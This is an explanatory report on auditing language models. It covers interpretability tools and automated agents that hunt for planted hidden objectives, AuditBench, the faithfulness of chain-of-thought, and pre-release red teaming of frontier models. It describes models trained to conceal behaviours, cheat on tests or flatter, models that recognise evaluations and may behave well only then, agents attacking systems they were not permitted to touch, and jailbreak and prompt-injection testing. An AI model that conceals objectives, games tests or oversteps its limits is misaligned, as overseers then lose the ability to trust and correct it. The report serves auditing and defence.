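For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. Single positions in such a list, or neurons, can be hard to interpret. In a famous example from an image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features, which researchers hope will each have one meaning. A common version works like this:

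1. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Most of them are zero.
2. Each feature has a direction d, a fixed list of numbers as long as h. A decoder multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction: ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training looks for the encoder and directions that minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them.
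4. A person or another model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest, and gives it a label.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activation perfectly from the first two features, with strengths of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5. Training favours using the third alone because the total strength is 5 rather than 7. The auditor then sees one active feature, but the model may still be using two separate quantities, because the training procedure only rewards a short description.

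The labels are uncertain too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a label can work well on one set of texts and fail when the data change.

In the hidden-objective game, an auditor could ask the model for a recipe, list the features that were active while it wrote about chocolate, and read the texts in which those features were strongest. If one of those texts was the invented Oxford study, the auditor had almost found the hidden objective.

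### Automated auditors

A program can replay the game from scratch with different tools, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described a language-model agent that chats with the audited model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick with their first hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

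Running more agents helps only if someone can recognise the right answer. With ten independent agents that each succeed 13% of the time, at least one would be right in 75% of cases (1 − 0.87^10). But the other reports would contain wrong answers, some of them plausible. Anthropic also cautions that it developed the agents on the same model it tested them on, so the figures may not be representative.

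Winning depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. However, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic had trained on the suspect model's own data, and failed with one trained on texts that did not include the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that sparse autoencoders may partly serve as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents. That is still useful to a developer who has the documents, but less so if the harmful data are very rare or no particular documents caused the problem.

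### Turning internal activity into text

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary English. It consists of two modified copies of the model under investigation. The first reads an activation and writes a description. The second reads only that description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure by the fraction of variance explained:

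FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 3, the FVE is 0.7. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well on this measure without being true or even readable. To keep descriptions readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of texts, then penalise descriptions that move too far from that style.

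They gave the tool to an automated auditor in the hidden-objective game, without access to the training data. The auditor found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's description of an activation near the start of the reply mentioned something like known biases of reward models. The tool began as a copy of a model that had learned from the invented documents, though nobody had trained the tool itself on them. An auditor of a real model could also start the tool from a copy of that model, given access to its parameters.

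This is a real advance on what the fourth team could do, but the auditor still failed more than five times out of six. A few other details also matter to anyone who wants to use such a reading as evidence:

- When the researchers applied the tool two-thirds of the way through the model's layers instead of just before the middle, it did not mention reward models at all. A reading that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there.
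- The descriptions can contain inventions. One stated that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it did not. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.
- The tool did not help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits. Its main use was in connecting a habit to its cause.
- The researchers had changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. That seems fair, but it favours the kind of evidence that the new tool produces.

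Auditing agents that could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the invented study, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there.

Anthropic has also used the tool to check whether its safety tests seem real to the model. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while programming, the descriptions suggested that it suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases, although it never wrote this. For real conversations on Claude's website, the figure was below 1%. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the figure fell or stayed about the same. But in a test involving blackmail, the tool found fewer suspicions than the model wrote down, because it read only 50 tokens from each long reply. The percentages are therefore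 more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects it is being tested.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

The hidden-objective game uses only one model, so a tool may succeed by luck or because it happens to suit that model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained four versions for each behaviour, two on documents describing it and two on example conversations. In each pair, one version received stronger training against admitting the behaviour.

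The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It ran 16 times on each suspect with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
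| Replies whose first words the auditor supplies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| No added tool | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the top three requires access to the model's internal activity. Asking a model to write the user's side of a conversation can reveal what the training data looked like. One planted behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback, which the auditor rarely found through ordinary chat. When it had the model write user messages, some of these users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor tested how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

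Tools that read or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though they helped in individual cases. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, they raised successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, while two of the methods that use a helper model reached 15.

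Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from evidence. In one case, the audited model's planted behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed the agent features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The agent also never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

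The benchmark is generous because it allows the agent ten guesses. A report with nine wrong suspicions and one right one may be a good start for an investigation, but it does not meet the standard for an audit finding. The success rate also does not measure how often the agent would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The sample is small. A method that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still find all three about one time in twenty. Anthropic also had not trained these saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

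Later work has not shown that any one method is clearly best. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, do not clearly help automated auditors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the text descriptions by using several layers and token positions, and reduced the number of false claims. They also found that longer training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) instead describes retraining a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. This can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor does not know what triggers it, but nobody has yet compared it with the other methods.

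### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

One objection to all these experiments is that real flaws may not look like planted ones. Training a model intensively on one strange habit may leave traces that a natural flaw would not.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this on behaviours that nobody had planted. Their software looks through a model's ordinary replies for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma 3 model had to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. The input names had misled it. After the software changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies.

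The researchers then gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, but none of these tools improved the predictions. This held for two suspect models and for agents from three companies, even after a stronger model spent a night trying to find better prompts and settings.

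Their explanation is convincing. A planted secret tends to turn up in the activations even if nothing in the prompt relates to it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong there. In the Gemma example, the names "max" and "min" and the wrong range are already in the text. The auditor needs to know that one caused the other, which the tools rarely show. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link explicitly in only 0.6% of cases.

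How easily a hidden behaviour can be found also depends on how researchers plant it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, but the tools still found it far more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to detect when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it at the end. It was usually much harder still to detect when the model had learned it by imitating another model's replies.

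Defenders of planted behaviours can reply that no one knows the true cause of most natural ones, so an auditor's answers can't be scored. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their test avoids this problem only by choosing behaviours whose causes an auditor can find by editing the prompt, without looking inside the model. Interpretability is most valuable for questions that such edits may not settle, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested.

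Reading the activations has also helped in natural cases. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The text descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues respond that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in the three other published cases they examined.

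Planted behaviours may in one respect be harder to find than natural ones, because researchers usually train the model not to admit them. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, by contrast, was obvious to many users within days.

The objection seems mostly right about tools that read internal activity. If such a tool fails on a planted behaviour, there is little reason to trust it on a natural one, meaning one that nobody intended. If it succeeds, its success rate probably overstates how well it would do on natural behaviours, so it still needs testing on those. Editing prompts works on both kinds. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 and requires only permission to query the model.

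### Does the written reasoning give the real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is the easiest evidence for an auditor to get. But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and it need not describe what determined the answer, even though it looks like the explanation a customer or regulator would want.

In the standard test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that in early experiments such biases could reduce accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the test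 in 2025 on newer models that developers had trained to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that these models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they relied on it.

An auditor therefore learns little when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a hint determines 30 of 100 answers, and the reasoning mentions it in six of those. The hint also determined 24 of the other 94 answers, or about 26%. Seeing no mention of the hint lowers the probability that it determined an answer only from 30% to 26%. The six mentions are still useful. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the 2025 study, monitoring the reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

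Tests that use hints may understate how faithful written reasoning is, because a model can follow a hint without any reasoning. It may, however, be unable to do a long calculation without writing down the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. This suggests that auditors should trust the written reasoning more for a complicated plan than for a simple preference. To check a particular case, they can delete a step or insert an error and see whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the model probably did not depend on that step.

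Tests of models' internals suggest similar gaps. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed internal concepts and measured the effect on the answer. Some of the concepts that affected the answer did not appear in the written reasoning. Models can also make a mistake in one step and silently correct it later, so the answer is right even though the written steps don't lead to it.

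The problem may be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey of Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, fewer tasks require them to write down their steps.

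### What interpretability researchers now expect

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how a neural network works. Lindsey writes that this has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Turning a network's internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

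Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding the network itself. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an old image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. If language models are similar, auditors could remove one source of error by studying the neurons directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder. They would still have to test which neurons caused a behaviour by changing them and observing the effect.

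## Red teaming before the release of a frontier model

Red teamers do not know whether there is anything to find, unlike the teams that searched for a hidden objective, who knew that researchers had planted one. The developer uses the red teamers' results to decide what to fix and whether to release the model.

Red teamers testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, concentrate on two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while it works for the user.

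OpenAI's GPT-6 series is a good example because both the company and outside testers have published results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, covers the first model in the series. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers its successor and came out on 17 November, the same day as the model.

### Choosing the harms and the testers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy, covers three severe risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's scenarios therefore include the disruption of critical infrastructure, a break-in to the international financial system that costs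 billions, and attacks that the model starts by itself.

Testers mostly find the kinds of harm they look for, which is partly why GPT-4o's flattery got through testing in 2025. OpenAI also tested Astra for less catastrophic problems, such as unsafe replies to teenagers and unauthorised purchases.

Several groups did the testing:

| Testers | What they tested | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's staff and automated attackers | Jailbreaks | Could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies |
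| Four private red-teaming organisations | Jailbreaks | Could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Prompt injection | A version with safeguards on |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | Refusal of harmful biology requests | A version with safeguards on |
| Irregular, a security company | Skill at cyberattacks | Isolated computers without public internet access |

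Irregular tested the model's capability, meaning how much harm it could do if nothing stopped it. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak testers checked whether an outsider could get the released product to use that skill. A developer needs both results, because a jailbreak of a weak model does little damage.

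*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI built to automate attacks on its other models and considers too effective to release.

### Access, effort and grading

These testers had much more information than most real attackers have. When an attack failed, OpenAI's staff could read the model's reasoning to see why, and adjust the next attempt. The outside organisations could tell which layer of protection had stopped them. The layers are refusals that the model learned in training, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and replies), and later detection of suspicious activity. If testers with this much access find nothing, that is better evidence that the protections work than if ordinary customers find nothing.

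One measured part of Astra's automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 1,000 older Nvidia chips running for a little over eight days. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported over 700,000 hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different prohibited requests. Astra may still have been tested as much, because its figure covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing that the attackers used. OpenAI also says that its attackers have become more efficient. GPU-hours are a poor measure of thoroughness, since a program can use thousands of them on small variations of one bad idea.

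OpenAI does not name the four private organisations or give the number of days and attempts, but it does explain the grading. The graders first assessed how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocked. If it unlocked some, they tested whether the model still worked well, because a jailbreak may also make the answers worse. For cyberattacks, they screened jailbreaks with a small set of exploit-writing tasks and then ran a full benchmark.

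None of the four organisations found a jailbreak of Astra that met these criteria, although a trick that produced one dangerous answer might not have qualified. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. The company added protections against them and continued testing. It is unclear whether those jailbreaks would have met the criteria for the outside testers.

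Results also depend on who decides what the model should refuse. In OpenAI's refusal tests, Astra scored 99.8% for safety on severe biology prompts and 97.0% on "dual-use" ones, which have both harmless and harmful uses. SecureBio used its own prompts and its own standard for what the model should refuse, and found that Astra, with safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests it should have, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave instead of refusing varied in risk. An auditor would have to read a sample of the requests Astra answered before deciding whether the 82.9% is a problem.

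A safer model may be less useful. In the same test, the share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for safety, so an auditor should always ask for both the safety score and the share of harmless requests answered.

### A fix shortly before release

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a better record of how a finding led to a fix. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test, SecureBio asks the model for help evading the safety screening of synthetic DNA orders. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of these requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

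On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused 100% of the requests. Versions with the full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so customers would probably not have got this help even without the fix. But the model's own refusals still matter, because a jailbreak may get past a classifier and OpenAI may switch classifiers off for trusted customers.

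This red teaming was useful because an outsider found a serious weakness within days, the developer responded, and the same outsider tested again.

However, the retest used the same benchmark, and OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed, so the fix might work on those requests but not on similar ones. A stronger retest would add requests that the developer has not seen. OpenAI does something similar in its standard jailbreak test, where half the prompts come from an attacker that it did not use in training.

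OpenAI also had little time to act on the findings, because SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November and OpenAI released the model on the 17th. If SecureBio had found another serious problem in the last week, OpenAI would have had to fix it within days, postpone the launch, or rely on the classifiers.

Newer models can be easier to jailbreak than older ones. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that jailbreak resistance had worsened in both GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse in high-risk areas, but he thinks this only partly solved the problem.

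### The release decision and what OpenAI withholds

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. For Astra, the group worked from an internal report, and OpenAI published only a summary of it. OpenAI withholds information that could help attackers, including its detailed biological scenarios and the names of products in which Astra found flaws that may still be unpatched.

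Those are good reasons to keep information from the public, but not from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. They also do not explain why readers cannot be told how many days the four outside organisations had.

A system card can change after publication, so an auditor should note which version they used. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because the earlier test was misconfigured.

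### What a test without failures supports

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit of about 3/n, which also applies to an auditor's random queries, is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 1,000 attempts all fail, the upper limit is therefore about 0.3%. This sounds low, but attackers can try more than once:

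| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The 95% in the middle row follows from the definition of the upper limit. If the true rate is at that limit, testers had a 5% chance of finding nothing in 1,000 attempts, so an attacker who makes another 1,000 has a 95% chance of finding something. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a test that finds nothing cannot by itself rule out that an equally persistent attacker will succeed.

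The limit also depends on the attempts being independent. If the 1,000 attempts are 20 ideas with 50 wordings each, and all wordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the sample size is closer to 20. The upper limit is then 14%, and it applies to the share of similar ideas that would work, not to methods that nobody on the team thought of.

### Finding failures and counting them

A red team can prove that a jailbreak exists, but its success rate does not show how often the model fails in normal use, because the testers deliberately target the model's weakest points. To estimate how common a failure is, a developer has to sample cases that resemble real use.

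OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the series, by simulating 50,319 coding tasks from inside the company and checking the model's work for misbehaviour. GPT-6 Sol got 42 flags for serious misbehaviour, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 6% and 57%, assuming the flags are independent.

This kind of sample has the opposite weakness from red teaming. We can learn almost nothing about jailbreaks from it, because OpenAI's employees were presumably not trying to build weapons. Random samples of public conversations may not help much either. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a serious attack, a sample of 50,000 has only a 39% chance of containing one.

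### How to read the published percentages

OpenAI gives these figures for the share of jailbreak attempts that each model refused, without the classifiers and other safeguards of the released product:

| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
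| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is probably real, but the table exaggerates it, because the attackers wrote these prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models. If two equally robust models each failed on a random 10% of prompts, and the testers kept only the prompts that the old model failed on, the old model would refuse 0% of them and the new one about 90%. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models' low scores are expected for this reason.

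The margins of error suggest about 400 prompts per subject, so Astra probably gave unsafe help on about 34 of the cyberattack prompts. The other layers would have blocked some of those replies in the real product.

A fixed set of prompts also can't adapt as a real attacker does. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed new attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against attackers that read each reply and change their strategy. A model passes only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget. Astra did better on this test than earlier models.

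OpenAI's automated prompt injection attempts failed 96.23% of the time against Astra's predecessor and 99.79% of the time against Astra. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker making 100 of them would have a 98% chance of at least one success against the predecessor and a 19% chance against Astra. That is a big improvement, but a company whose software reads thousands of emails from strangers every day should still expect some attacks to work.

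### Which version did they test?

How dangerous a model is can depend on its safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a security flaw, under its standard settings. It completed 92% for security teams in a trusted-access programme called Daybreak Blue. A red-team result under one of these settings is therefore poor evidence of how the model behaves under the other.

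Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from 1 September covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The 5.2 versions, which Anthropic released in November, come in the same two forms. If a red team fails to get dangerous help from Fable, that may be because the model refuses or because a separate safeguard blocks the request. Testing Mythos can help the red team tell which.

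When a model version has fewer safeguards, safety depends more on who has access to it. OpenAI's scenarios include attackers who take over a trusted customer's account. An auditor should check whether anyone also tested the identity checks, for example by applying for access in the name of a fake company.

OpenAI trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model from November 2026, to find and confirm exploitable flaws. It has its own system card, which it needs because its training and customers differ from Astra's.

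### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 8.83% of cases, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work that the simulation was based on, the figure was 0.75%. These are probably underestimates, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

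This makes one of Astra's best results hard to interpret. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted an easier target in the surrounding test system, which the models had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised that the target was planted. The news site Transformer raised the concern that Astra might pretend to be well behaved to pass such tests. OpenAI built this test after its models broke into real systems during an evaluation, and it accepts that Astra's rate of zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

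OpenAI checked its results for GPT-6 Sol by leaving out every coding task in which any of the compared models had written that it might be in a test. Serious flags still fell by about 37%, almost the same reduction as before. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check cannot exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing so.

Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of recognising tests, and he thinks it safe to assume that this will continue with every later version unless OpenAI changes course. Two releases are limited evidence for that prediction, but the trend is in the wrong direction, and we will need more realistic tests to find out how much it matters.

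A model's ability to recognize tests is a smaller problem for jailbreak testing. Real attackers' requests look much like red-team tests, so a model that refuses every request resembling a test will also refuse many real attackers. But a model that avoids forbidden shortcuts only when it suspects a trap may take them in ordinary work.

### Two large exercises from 2025

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, reviews more than 80 operations. For each one, the team describes the system, the person who might cause the failure, the technique, the underlying weakness and the harm. The person may be an attacker or an ordinary user who triggers the failure by accident.

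"Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" reports that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. It advises testers to attack the whole product, since the weak point may lie outside the AI model. In one case, it was an outdated video-processing component. The paper recommends automation for covering more ground, but wants people to judge the results in specialised fields, in different cultures and in conversations with users in distress. It also distinguishes red teaming from benchmarks, which measure already defined harms.

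The paper collects one company's experiences with cases that the company chose itself. It gives good advice on how to test but no failure rates that an auditor could compare with other companies'.

A public competition in the same year produced far more data. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios, for example by trying to get an agent to reveal private data or make a forbidden payment. More than 60,000 of the attacks succeeded.

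About 3.3% of the attacks succeeded, but this rate depends as much on the participants as on the agents, because beginners made hopeless attempts and skilled people reused attacks that worked. The organisers collected some of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not much more robust.

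Gray Swan's newer tests suggest progress. It selected 1,810 attacks from its competitions in early 2026 and used them on Astra with the model's safeguards on. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks and scenarios differ from those of 2025, so the two years' results are not directly comparable.

An attacker with more time could succeed more often than 8.5% of the time, depending on how the failures are spread across scenarios. If every scenario has the same chance of failure per attempt, about 0.6%, the attacker would succeed within 100 attempts 45% of the time. If 8.5% of the scenarios always fail and the rest never do, the rate would stay at 8.5%, and the developer could concentrate on fixing those scenarios. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which help show how fast the risk grows.

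### Government testing

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release.

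An executive order on 2 June then instructed a small group of national security officials to create a classified benchmark for cyberattack skills. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), developers who take part will give the government up to 30 days with any model that passes the classified threshold, before its first release to "trusted partners" such as infrastructure companies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that outsiders cannot catch mistakes, and suggests that independent research centres with security clearance check the assessments. It also wants public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

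The White House completed the testing framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stresses that participation is voluntary and that the tests cover only cybersecurity. As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. An auditor who reads that a model "completed government testing" but doesn't know the procedure cannot tell how long the test took, which version the government tested, or whether a bad result would have had any effect.

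AISI also depends on cooperation from developers, because no British law obliges them to submit a model before release. It publishes some of its results. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". Once a model can pass the hardest test, AISI needs a new one to measure how much better the next model is.

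A voluntary EU code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to the AI Act's adversarial testing duty for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers who sign it promise to send the AI Office a safety report before they release such a model, and to use independent outside evaluators in many cases. But the developer organises the testing, and no EU official has to approve the release.

### Does red teaming only reassure people?

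In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues compared how organisations use the term "red teaming". They found large differences in its purpose, what was tested, the testers' resources and what happened afterwards. They accept that red teaming can be valuable, but think presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre.

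The Astra card gives critics some grounds to question the independence of the testing. OpenAI chose the harms, selected the testers, set the criteria for a serious jailbreak and made the final decision. It says its long relationships with the four organisations are an advantage because the testers know its policies and safeguards. That is plausible, but a tester that hopes for another contract may also be reluctant to embarrass its client. Readers may then take "four outside organisations found nothing" to mean that the model is safe.

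Defenders of red teaming reply that few people in the field claim to prove safety. Companies have paid people to attack their computer networks for decades, though no such test can prove a network has no flaws. The aim is to find flaws before criminals do and to make attacks harder. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and wants them to take considerable time and effort to find. SecureBio's discovery in October is a good example of what would be lost without outside testing.

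Red teaming is a good way to find flaws, but it is weak evidence that none remain. If a developer says that its fixes have made a model harder to attack, it should measure how long attacks take. It could pay several skilled teams to work until each finds a serious jailbreak, both before and after the fixes, and report the hours. If the typical time rises from 40 hours to 400, the developer has evidence for its claim. A team that gives up without finding a jailbreak also provides useful information, as long as the developer reports how many hours the team spent.

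### What an auditor should ask to see

- The list of harms that the developer considered, including those it decided not to test, and the reasons.
- The exact version and safeguards that each team tested, and every change between that version and the released one.
- The testers' contracts, to see who paid them and whether they could publish bad results without permission.
- The dates, working hours, number of attempts and number of distinct ideas.
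- A file for every finding, with the severity, the fix and the retest, including a retest on attacks that the developer had not seen.
- A random sample of transcripts, including ones that the graders marked as harmless.
- The result that would have stopped the release, in a document from before the tests began, and the minutes of the decision.
- The jailbreaks that outsiders reported in the first months after release, and whether the red team had tried anything similar.

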